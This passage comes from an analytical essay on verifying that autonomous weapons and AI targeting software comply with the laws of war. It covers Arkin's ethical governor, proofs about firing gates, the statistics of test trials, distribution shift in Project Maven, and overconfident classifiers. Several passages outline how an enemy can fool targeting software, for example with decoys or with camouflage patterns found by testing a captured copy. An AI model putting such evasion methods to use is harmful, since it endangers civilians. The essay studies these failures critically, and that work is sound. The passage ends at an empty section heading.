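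But the law requires only feasible precautions, and Gillard (2018) notes that what is feasible varies between a planned strike and one in the heat of battle. A drone that can circle for an hour gives its users more chances to check than a soldier under fire has, so the law requires more of them. The drone's users could therefore make fewer mistakes than the soldier and still violate the rule more often.

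### Inside the ethical governor

The best-known attempt to write these rules as software is Arkin's ethical governor, which his laboratory described in 2009. The governor sits between the program that controls a robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. Whenever the program proposes lethal force, the governor allows or blocks it.

Programmers first write the law as a list of constraints, each a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint has a plain description for the operator and a logical form that a computer can evaluate. For cultural property, for example, the logical form is true if the robot has identified a target near a cultural landmark, and the robot must then hold its fire. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Constraints from a single mission's rules of engagement go into short-term memory.

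The governor then needs evidence, which comes from the robot's perception software. For each object, the software gives a label, such as "combatant", and an estimated probability that the label is correct. Before the mission, someone sets a probability threshold for each label. The robot may not attack a target that falls below the threshold, but it could move for a better look. IHL doesn't specify what the threshold should be. If it is 95% and the software's estimates are accurate, one in twenty of the people labelled combatants with a probability of exactly 95% will not be combatants. Someone must decide whether this leaves "doubt" in the sense of Article 50, a legal question, before setting the threshold. Once set, the threshold can be looked up, unlike the one a soldier uses.

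If the target passes the threshold, the governor checks the attack against each prohibition and blocks it if it would break any of them. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot reclassifies the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner. When no prohibition applies, the governor checks for an obligation. The robot may fire only if at least one of its orders requires it to, such as an order to engage enemy convoys.

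The last step is proportionality. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and searches for the release position that would cause the least harm without breaking a prohibition. It compares that harm with a table that grades military necessity from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 a low amount, levels 3 and 4 a medium amount, and level 5 a high amount. If even the best position would cause too much harm, the program tries a less effective weapon. If it runs out of weapons, it does not fire. The researchers called the values in the table purely hypothetical. A real system would need actual values, and the experts in *Unreliable Protection* could not agree on them.

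In the first of two simulated missions that the laboratory described in detail, a drone found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, and it reported which constraint it had applied. The constraint's written description covers historic monuments and buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity. It does not mention cemeteries, so whoever set up the simulation had to decide that this one qualified. IHL also does not protect every soldier who stands near a cultural site, so the refusal, though humane, was based partly on a rule the programmers had made themselves.

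In the second mission, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a position from which the drone could drop a 500-pound guided bomb without damaging either building, though the bomb might kill the people in the taxi. The table allowed this, and because the program stopped at the first acceptable weapon, it did not try the drone's Hellfire missiles, to which the researchers had assigned a far smaller blast. The duty to take precautions extends to the choice of weapon (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, 2023). A lawyer might still defend the bomb, because the simulation gave it a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and the Hellfire only 20%. But the program did not weigh that difference against the danger to the people in the taxi.

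These runs tested whether the governor follows its rules when it has the right facts. They did not test whether a robot could get those facts, because the drone already had the information that the soldiers were soldiers and the convoy was hostile. The researchers called accurate identification "a major assumption". Neither mission included anyone who was surrendering, and such a run would probably have added little, since the simulator would have had to supply the fact that the person was surrendering.

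The governor still has an advantage over a squad in verification, because an auditor can read every constraint, spot the decision about cemeteries and object to it. But an investigator may never learn what a sergeant told soldiers before a patrol.

### Sassòli's condition

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law, argued in 2014 that autonomous weapons might improve respect for IHL. They would have to perceive the necessary information and apply the law to it, and their makers would have to ensure that they do not depart from their programming. Sassòli does not think that targeting decisions require subjective value judgements that a machine could not make. But he says there must first be agreement on how to interpret certain rules when a machine carries out an attack within parameters that people have set.

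States are some way from meeting it. Bruun and colleagues describe one dispute, over the requirement to direct each attack at a "specific military objective". Some lawyers think that a class of targets, such as enemy radars, is specific enough, while others think that an autonomous weapon must be directed at one particular target. Suppose an army launches a drone to destroy any enemy radar in a valley, and it hits one. Testers should mark this as a success on the first reading, but on the second the attack was already unlawful at launch, because the army had not chosen a particular radar.

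Bruun and colleagues also held a workshop in 2022 where 27 legal experts discussed, among other topics, how far the law lets people rely on machines. One reason participants gave for a limit was that some rules require contextual judgements that nobody can translate into technical indicators. Sassòli could reply that soldiers have to apply the same rules, so the rules must have some content that people can write down. For proportionality, the evidence from *Unreliable Protection* weakens this reply. If experienced officers who understand the principle still give very different answers, either the answer involves a value judgement or most of them are wrong and nobody can tell which.

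States could settle the matter by agreeing on numbers, but they have reasons not to. If they published a limit of ten civilian deaths, for example, an enemy could shield every radio station by keeping eleven civilians beside it. More modestly, Bruun and colleagues recommend that states work through specific scenarios and say what the law permits, prohibits and requires in each. Where states agree, testers could use their answers to grade both officers and machines.

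### What a proof covers

For a few rules, engineers can do better than testing. Suppose they build a small program, a gate, and wire the weapon so that no command to fire can reach it by any other route. They can then prove a statement about the gate's code:

if the weapon fires, then *p* lies inside area *A*, the clock reads *T* or earlier, and *p* is more than *r* metres from every site on the protected list.

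Here *p* is the aim point the computer has calculated. A proof covers every possible input, much as a proof in geometry covers every triangle, while a test covers only the situations that testers happen to try. A commander can order soldiers not to fire across a river but cannot prove that they will obey.

The calculated aim point may be wrong. If engineers know that the error never exceeds *e* metres, they can move the boundary of the permitted area inwards by *e* and add *e* to *r*, and the statement then holds for the true aim point too. But jamming or false satellite signals can push the error beyond *e*, and no proof about the gate can rule that out. Each rule in the table depends on something outside the code.

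| Rule | What engineers can prove | What the proof takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| No fire outside an area | The gate blocks every command with a calculated aim point outside the area | The position error stays within its limit, and the weapon lands where it aims |
| No fire after a time limit | The gate blocks every command once the clock passes the limit | The clock is right |
| No fire at a listed site | The gate blocks every command with an aim point too close to a site on the list | The list is complete and its coordinates are correct |
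| No fire at civilians | The gate blocks every attack on a person whom the software labels a civilian | The label is right |

For the first three rules, people can check the assumptions separately, by testing the clock or reviewing the list. A gate with the right coordinates and a correct aim point would have stopped the 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital, however the crew interpreted the building's arch. These rules differ from the law, though. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters launch attacks from it and ignore a warning, so a gate that always blocks strikes on hospitals is stricter than IHL. The same gate wouldn't block a strike on a family driving through the permitted area.

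The assumption in the last row contains nearly the whole problem. Nobody can specify in mathematical terms which patterns of pixels show a civilian, so engineers have no statement to prove. They can prove narrower things about image-recognition software, such as that slightly changing the brightness of the pixels in a particular picture will not change its label, but such a proof can hold even when the label is wrong.

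Proofs about code used to take a lot of work. Engineers needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2026 that work shrank considerably, because AI models can now write many of these proofs in a form that a computer can check. An arms manufacturer now has less excuse for fielding a gate without a proof. But the last row of the table doesn't change, because somebody still has to specify what should be proved about the software.

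### Lawful killing and mercy

Even a machine that broke no rules might kill people whom soldiers would have spared. In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky accept for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons may follow IHL better than people do. They object that IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to, and that autonomous weapons would systematically use all the force the law allows.

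Their example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". He also admitted that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed. A soldier in his position would pass a test of compliance whether he fired or not.

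Heller replies that anyone who argues from compassion must also count the soldiers who feel none and deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky accept the point about anger and cruelty, so they argue mainly from choice. A soldier can always decline to shoot, even for a reason that nobody foresaw or can explain. They therefore see an important difference between autonomous weapons and decision support, which still leaves the decision to a person.

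Engineers could build in some restraint, such as a rule against shooting unarmed soldiers who are running away. That would be a kind of mercy, but somebody would have to think of each case in advance, and few programmers would have thought of a soldier holding up his trousers as he ran. Arkin's governor blocks every attack that its orders do not require, but once an attack has passed all its checks, the robot cannot choose to spare the target.

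Nobody knows how often soldiers show such mercy, because holding fire seldom leaves a record, but it could matter a good deal when comparing them with machines. Suppose soldiers and a machine each meet 1,000 enemy combatants whom they may lawfully shoot. The soldiers spare 30 of them and the machine spares none, but the machine also avoids ten unlawful killings of civilians that the soldiers would have committed. The machine has the better compliance record, but 20 more people die. Many people would still prefer the machine, because the ten were civilians and the 30 might fight again the next day. Shany and Shereshevsky would not, and measuring violations could not settle that disagreement.

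## How many trials it takes to show a low error rate

Testing is the strongest argument for machines. Once testers have cases with agreed answers, they can run a targeting program through thousands of them overnight, while a soldier would need weeks. But a few thousand trials can prove less than they seem to, because the worst errors are rare.

### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose testers show a program 3,000 street scenes containing only civilians, and it never proposes an attack. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would get through any one scene with a probability of 0.999, and through all 3,000 with a probability of 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. For *n* independent trials without a failure, the general rule is:

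95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded from 2.996. Trials are independent if a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely.

Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 13 or 14 failures over the 13,500 strikes of the American campaign in Iran.

Good programs also have trouble passing this test. A program that fails on average once in 2,000 trials, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in all to reach the same bound, and if it fails twice they need about 6,300.

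*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years.

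Software that keeps aircraft in the air requires far more testing. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait about 114 years, on average, to see a single failure. The paper concludes that testing cannot demonstrate such reliability.

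Butler and Finelli's conclusion doesn't rule out useful tests of targeting software, because a standard of 1 error in 1,000 decisions is much easier to check. They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. They calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard takes over a million years for a system with ten inputs a second, but only 1.3 years for a system with one input a day. A drone that makes one attack decision a day might fit the exception. But somebody also has to determine whether each answer was right, which may require a panel of lawyers for targeting decisions. Butler and Finelli note that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program.

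Ashmore (2014), writing at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. In targeting, this is practical for the more common errors. A ministry that would accept a mistaken strike on a crowded school no more than once in a million decisions would need three million trials without such a strike to show that its software met the standard.

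### Beating a soldier's error rate

To show that a machine does better than soldiers, testers have to measure both. If the soldiers' error rate is *p*₁ and the machine's is *p*₂, the number of trials that each side needs is roughly:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference, in either direction, when none exists. The 0.84 sets the test's power, the chance of detecting the difference if it is real, at 80%. If soldiers wrongly attack in 2% of cases and the machine in 1%, the formula gives about 2,300 trials of each. The testers would expect about 46 errors by the soldiers and 23 by the machine.

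| Soldiers' error rate | Machine's error rate | Trials needed of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% | 1.6% | 17,300 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.02% | 0.01% | 235,000 |

The number of trials needed rises quickly as the improvement gets smaller or the errors get rarer. Kalra and Paddock found the same with cars. Showing a 20% improvement on the human death rate would take 11 billion miles of driving, and showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion.

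Extra runs of the software can't replace the trials of soldiers. Even if testers knew that the machine's error rate was exactly 1%, they would need about 1,500 trials of soldiers to show that the human rate was higher. If they already knew that soldiers err in 2% of cases, about 1,300 trials of the machine alone would be enough to show that its rate was lower.

Kalra and Paddock made that second assumption, treating the human death rate as known, and called their results optimistic for that reason. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, human driving is getting safer, and people underreport injuries and crashes. The problem is much worse for armies, because nobody has measured how often soldiers violate the law per decision.

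A ministry could also test whether the machine's error rate is more than half a percentage point higher than soldiers', which is easier than testing whether it is lower. If the true rates are 1% for the machine and 2% for soldiers, about 1,000 trials of each would be enough. Passing this test would show that the machine is an acceptable substitute for soldiers, which is less than Arkin and others have claimed.

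### Thirty scenarios, a hundred times each

These numbers assume independent trials, and tests of targeting software seldom supply them. Suppose testers film 30 scenarios, such as a checkpoint at dusk or a market after an explosion, and make 100 variants of each by changing people's clothes or the camera's angle. They now have 3,000 trials. But software that copes with one view of the checkpoint will probably cope with the next, so the hundredth variant adds little information. Survey statisticians have a standard correction:

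effective number of trials = *N* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

Here *N* is the total number of trials, *m* is the number in each scenario, and *ρ* is the correlation between outcomes in the same scenario. *ρ* is 0 if those outcomes are no more alike than outcomes from different scenarios, and 1 if they are always identical. If *ρ* is only 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, and the 3,000 trials count as about 275 independent ones. After a test with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 90 instead of 1 in 1,000.

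Adding more variants of each scenario barely helps. With the same correlation, 30 scenarios can never count as more than 300 independent trials, even with a million variants of each. Adding new scenarios helps much more, since 570 scenarios with ten variants each would count as 3,000 independent trials.

If the software never fails, the test also gives no information about the correlation. Testers have to estimate it from an earlier version or a similar system that did fail, and a manufacturer will prefer a low estimate. With a correlation of 0.01, the same 3,000 trials count as about 1,500 independent ones.

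Soldiers' trials are correlated too, because a nervous soldier will make more mistakes throughout than a calm one. If 116 soldiers each judge 20 scenes, the testers have 2,320 trials. But if the correlation within each soldier's answers is 0.1, those trials give only as much information as 800 independent trials. The testers would need about 335 soldiers to make the comparison in the table's first row.

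If a program always gives the same output for the same input, testers learn nothing new by running the same scene again. Systems built on language models vary between runs, and armies have begun to adopt them. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and present commanders with options. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and asked which of their assumptions hold for such agents. An agent works through a chain of steps, so an early mistake can alter everything after it, and the errors in a run are correlated. Testers who ignore this correlation can estimate the average error rate correctly and still be far too confident in their estimate.

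Variation between runs can also hide a real effect. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the effects reported for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than this variation.

### What simulation adds

No army could stage hundreds of live scenarios for every system it buys, so testers rely on simulation. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes a procedure from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In the procedure, testers first simulate thousands of cases and measure performance against the standard. They then run live tests on unusual cases from across the system's range to check that its real behaviour matches the simulation.

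The second step is essential because simulated runs can't show how a drone behaves in situations that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the simulator omits 2% of the situations that the drone will meet, and the drone makes a wrongful attack in 10% of those. The real failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, even if millions of simulated runs were clean. Testers would need about 1,500 independent live trials, with situations occurring as often as they do in real use, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

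The Department of Defense guidebook also warns that a simulation can miss important failures unless it runs the system's actual software on the intended processors. The government can run that software only if it has bought the rights to it.

Soldiers can also train in simulators, but they know that nobody is shooting at them. An image classifier gives the same output for the same picture whether or not anyone is in danger. This gives machines an advantage in verification, as long as the test pictures are realistic.

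### When combatants are rare

Testers often use about as many combatants as civilians, because a test with few combatants would provide little evidence of whether the software can find them. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of combatants (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of civilians (its specificity). In a test with equal numbers of each, 95% of the people it flags are combatants. Now suppose an army uses it to screen 10,000 people in a town where 1 person in 50 is a combatant.

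| | Combatants | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 190 | 490 | 680 |
| Cleared | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 680 people the classifier flags, about 28%, are combatants. The classifier works as well as it did in the test, but there are so many civilians that 5% of them outnumber all the combatants. An officer who had read that the software was 95% accurate and approved every flag would attack 490 civilians.

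Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that cleared everyone would be right about 98% of the people in the town. The guidebook gives the example of a program that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be "99.99999 percent accurate but useless".

For 95% of the flags to be right, the false ones would have to fall from 490 to 10, or about 1 in 1,000 civilians. Demonstrating an error rate that low takes about 3,000 independent trials on civilians with no false flags.

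The same arithmetic applies to a human guard, who with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity would also be wrong about most of the people he picked out. But a guard usually looks at people who have already given some cause for suspicion, whereas software can screen a whole town. An army that replaces guards with software may therefore lower the proportion of combatants among the people it judges, which makes each flag less reliable.

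*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that even simple accuracy depends on the mix of test cases. An imaginary classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports 94% accuracy, while another reverses the numbers and reports 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the figure is 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their results by those proportions.

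Wiesbrock therefore wants engineers to record how often each situation occurs in use, including correlations such as snow being more likely in winter, and to draw test cases in those proportions. His example is a driverless train, and railways can count their signals and level crossings. An army would have to guess the proportion of combatants in a town, and the enemy has an incentive to change it.

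Deliberately difficult cases reveal faults sooner, but testers can't use them to estimate the error rate in the field without weighting the results.

### The same fault in every copy

A second classifier could remove most of the false flags if it were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently. Checking the 680 flagged people, it would again flag about 181 combatants and 25 civilians, so 88% of the remaining flags would be right. But a man carrying a length of pipe on his shoulder might fool both classifiers, particularly if they learned from similar pictures.

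Butler and Finelli examined this problem in aircraft software. Engineers had hoped that separate teams could each write a program for the same task and let the programs vote, so that one team's mistake would rarely matter. If three programs each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than independence predicts.

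Copies of one program are an extreme case, because they all have the same faults. Suppose 1,000 drones each make one decision a day, and a fault makes them all choose wrongly when low sun shines on wet roads. Those conditions occur on one day in 100. A thousand soldiers who each err in 1% of the same number of decisions would make about ten mistakes a day. The drones would have the same average, but they would make no mistakes for weeks and then 1,000 in one day.

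A 50-day trial of those drones would have a 61% chance of missing the fault. The testers would then have 50,000 decisions without an error, and if they carelessly applied the rule of three, they would conclude that the failure rate was below 1 in 16,000 when it is really 1 in 100. For this fault, the trial would contain only 50 independent observations, one for each day's weather.

Soldiers' errors aren't fully independent either. A false report about a white car can mislead a whole battalion, and a bad commander can corrupt a unit. But soldiers differ in eyesight, temper and experience, so a scene that fools one often won't fool the next, who may speak up. Drones running identical software lack that protection, but once engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every drone at once, which isn't possible with a battalion's habits.

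Richard and colleagues warn that systems built on the same one or two AI models can fail together in ways that tests of a single system cannot reveal. They discuss buying from different suppliers as a safeguard, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests that this would help less than a buyer might hope.

### After an update

A test result describes the version of the software tested. When engineers change the software, the old trials are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

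With ordinary code, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function. Some have also tried to use the effect of earlier corrections to predict how reliable a program will be after the next one. Butler and Finelli describe a program that failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after six stages of debugging. The trend looked smooth enough to extend, but they calculated that meeting the aircraft standard would require removing 23 bugs, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

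Neural networks are harder to correct. As Wiesbrock points out, nobody can find the place in the code where a network mistook a cat for a dog. Engineers usually retrain the network on more examples, which may fix the error but also change its answers for scenes it used to get right.

Testers can respond by running the whole test again, which for software may take one night, but repeated testing makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. A version that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If a company submits 20 such versions, each to a fresh test, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The company can then sell that version with a perfect score, though an honest report would include the failed tests.

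Reusing the same test cases is no better, since developers can adjust the software until it passes them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, therefore requires a set of test data that the developers never see. It also requires plans for monitoring systems in service and retesting them when the design or environment changes. It doesn't specify how many trials are enough, and it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, until test procedures for them mature.

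Some systems change without an update. An agent with memory may carry earlier conclusions into later work. Richard and colleagues imagine one that maintains a picture of the sea from one watch to the next and passes on its own guesses along with the sensor data. The version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. One remedy they discuss is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system, give it a sample of the live inputs and compare its outputs with those of the system in service. The comparison can reveal that the system in service has changed, but testers still have to find out whether it has become worse.

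Evidence about soldiers also goes out of date. A battalion that did well in an exercise may behave differently after six months of fighting, when some of its members have died and others have gone home. But nothing changes the judgement of all its members overnight, the way a software update can change the behaviour of every machine that receives it.

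## Why test results may not hold in battle

A targeting program can also become less reliable while its software stays the same, because the conditions of the war change. Engineers call it distribution shift when the conditions in which people use a system differ from those in which it was trained and tested. A network that learns to recognise tanks from pictures learns whatever features separate the tanks from everything else in those pictures, which may include sand if every tank stood on it.

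Usually only some of the scenes in a war are new to the system, so its error rate has two parts:

error rate in use = (1 − *s*) × *e* + *s* × *u*

The error rate in battle is (1 − *s*)*e* + *su*, where *s* is the share of scenes unlike any in the test, *e* is the error rate on familiar scenes, and *u* is the error rate on unfamiliar ones. The test measures only *e*. If *e* is 1% and a tenth of the scenes are unfamiliar, the error rate in battle could be anything from 0.9% to 10.9%, depending on *u*. A million more trials on familiar scenes would give a more precise estimate of *e* but no information about *u*.

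Testers can weight their results to correct for a change in the mix of scenes, such as more fighting at night, provided they tested at night. Correcting for a change in what a scene means is much harder. Armed men in a pickup truck may be militia in January and farmers guarding their harvest in June, and the footage may look the same. Buildings change too. In February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. The school had stood inside a naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to a satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

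### An enemy who chooses the scenes

Unlike the weather, an enemy can look for the particular conditions in which a system fails. Suppose testers try many patterns of paint and netting on a tank, and the program misses the tank with 1 in 500 of them. An enemy who picked patterns at random would hide 0.2% of its tanks. But an enemy who has captured a copy of the program can try 2,000 patterns on it overnight, with a 98% chance of finding at least one that works, and then use it on every tank. The enemy couldn't do the same with a human sentry, whose eyesight can't be copied. Software is easy to test because it runs quickly and cheaply, which also makes it easy for an enemy to study.

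False targets are more dangerous to civilians than undetected tanks, which are mainly a military problem. A plywood tank with a heater inside, parked beside a farmhouse, may draw a bomb that kills the family. IHL permits decoys and camouflage as ruses of war, although it forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to kill. An enemy can therefore lawfully make the attacker's test results worthless. The attacker must still take feasible precautions, which here might mean checking whether the tank has left tracks.

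Jamming can also cut the link between a drone and its operator. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the Pentagon's main AI programme, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that American planners want drones that can select and pursue targets by themselves because they fear jamming. The planners she described had a war over Taiwan in mind. In such a war the drones would probably also meet unfamiliar ships, weather and decoys, so they would be operating without supervision when their decisions most needed checking.

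Manson learned that something as minor as spray on the camera of a small drone boat could stop the software from tracking a ship.

### Maven from the desert to the snow

The best-documented military example is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Its recognition software now supplies some of the detections used in the Maven Smart System. In the software's first field trial, in the Middle East in December 2017, it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time, UAS Vision reported. Accuracy rose to about 80% after just over a week and a handful of updates.

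*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that the software had a worse start in Somalia, where special forces found it useless and disconnected it. It analyzed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. After a contractor helped the troops adjust it, the software detected a person hiding in the bushes during a live raid whom the human screeners had all missed. More than half of its detections were still wrong.

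Engineers later got the software working fairly well in deserts. In the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30% or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, the software had trouble with tanks, could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, and failed to recognise objects in snow. Detection scores there dropped to between 10% and 30%. The Americans then collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had the manufacturers retrain the software, and the scores slowly began to recover.

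These percentages don't all measure the same thing. The Somali figure is the share of the software's detections that were right, while a "detection score" may also count the objects it missed. So the figures can't show whether Maven did better in Somalia than in the Philippines. Each sharp drop is still informative, because it followed a move to a new place.

Comparisons with people are scarcer. The Maven team struggled to say whether the software was better or worse than humans, partly because it had no human baseline. One comparison became public in 2024. According to Bloomberg figures relayed by York (2024), in *NYT*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven was right about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. York gives no figure for soldiers in snow. People probably do worse in snow too, but someone who has seen tanks only in summer will usually recognise a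 white one. The figures also don't show how well soldiers would do when tired or under fire.

Maven's software was worse than humans on tanks, at least, although a member of the team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The team argued more convincingly that the software could search far more territory than people can and pass on what it found for a person to check. *Modern War Institute's MWI Autonomy Papers 2 (2026)* also says that algorithms can exceed people in scale, but not necessarily in accuracy.

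Distinction also requires more than recognising objects. Shabibi recounts that during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The three men inside were, by Shabibi's description, farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and the third lost his right arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. If his account is right, an accuracy test that counted vehicles would still have recorded a success, because Maven correctly detected a vehicle.

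### Ninety per cent sure and mostly wrong

A system that fails in new conditions would be less dangerous if its confidence also dropped, because it could then hold fire or ask for help. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a trial, described by Air Force general Daniel Simpson in 2021, in which this did not happen. An experimental program did well in perfect conditions, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed it at an angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles using a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. The program was right perhaps 25% of the time, but "it was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

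Engineers call a program well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. Simpson did not explain how this program worked out its confidence, but a common method shows how such a gap can arise. A classifier gives each label it knows a score, *z*. It then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of label *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / sum of exp(*z*) over all the labels

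If the program has only two labels, "missile launcher" and "lorry", and a picture scores 5.0 for the first and 2.8 for the second, the program gives "missile launcher" a probability of 90%, even if the picture shows a grain silo. The calculation only compares the two labels with each other, so the result cannot indicate that neither fits.

This affects safeguards that designers of autonomous weapons propose, such as Arkin's ethical governor, which forbids an attack if the estimated probability that a target's label is correct falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 85%, a program like Simpson's could give the governor 100 labels, 75 of them wrong, and the governor would not block any of them for lack of confidence. An auditor reading the code would still find the rule and the threshold correctly implemented.

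Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and still thought the Air Force should pursue AI for target detection. His account does not show which change caused the poor results, since both the angle and the number of missiles changed, and he did not say how many images the testers used. More varied training data would probably have helped, but pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are hard to get. Researchers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images, which can supply a missing angle but not a missile that nobody on their side has seen.

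### What the public knows about today's systems

The Maven figures come from 2017 to 2024 and the Air Force trial is five years old. Image recognition has improved a lot since then, so these results are poor estimates of how often current systems go wrong. Few newer figures are available. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment in 2026, complained that the government won't say how the main systems work "or do they work at all".

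Manson's reporting is mixed. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and it has since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff software that can recognise a Chinese destroyer. She also heard that there were many problems and that accuracy was still lower than anyone would want. She told NPR (2026) of a claim that people can limit AI's capacity for error "rather well", and said it needs continual testing.

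Published measures of the Maven Smart System mostly cover speed and labour. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using the system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq. CSIS says the system can speed up decisions without making judgement worse, but gives no error rates to support this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war largely performed their tasks as programmed. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the software in the Philippines presumably ran as programmed too.

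Iran may have been a relatively easy case. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting works for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Iran's fixed military installations may fit that description. Planners can study a naval base for years before a war, which they can't do with a covered mobile launcher that arrived the night before.

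### The Vincennes and other human failures

People, too, may perform differently in battle than in tests. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the missile launch, and they mistook it for an attacking F-14 fighter. Men in the control room reported that it was descending towards the ship, although it was climbing.

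The ship's Aegis combat system correctly measured and recorded the climb, so the Navy's investigators could later compare the recording with what the men remembered. They concluded that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. Arkin uses the case to argue for machines, and it supports him on this point, because frightened people misread accurate sensor data.

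But a machine would not necessarily have held its fire. Aegis had supplied the aircraft's altitude but had not determined whether it was civilian, and the crew was misled partly by an electronic signal used to identify military aircraft. An operator picked up the signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the same airport, and attributed it to the airliner. Software that gave the signal the same weight could have made the same mistake, even though it feels no fear.

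Kraus reports a similar argument about the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. One Maven team member wrote on LinkedIn that the victims would still be alive if resistance to the project had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software that pointed out children near the car might well have helped, but it would have had to recognise them from above, and the crew had already discounted other signs that they were watching the wrong car.

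Stress can impair a person's judgment in battle, and the scene itself may differ from those used in training or testing, a problem called distribution shift. A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on both familiar and unfamiliar targets, and would test the soldiers both rested and exhausted. Publicly available figures cover almost none of these conditions. Human weakness also remains a problem when a person still has to approve the machine's target. With a decision support system, unfamiliar terrain can make the system's proposal less reliable at the same time as fear impairs the judgment of the officer checking it.

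### Narrow limits, warnings and retraining

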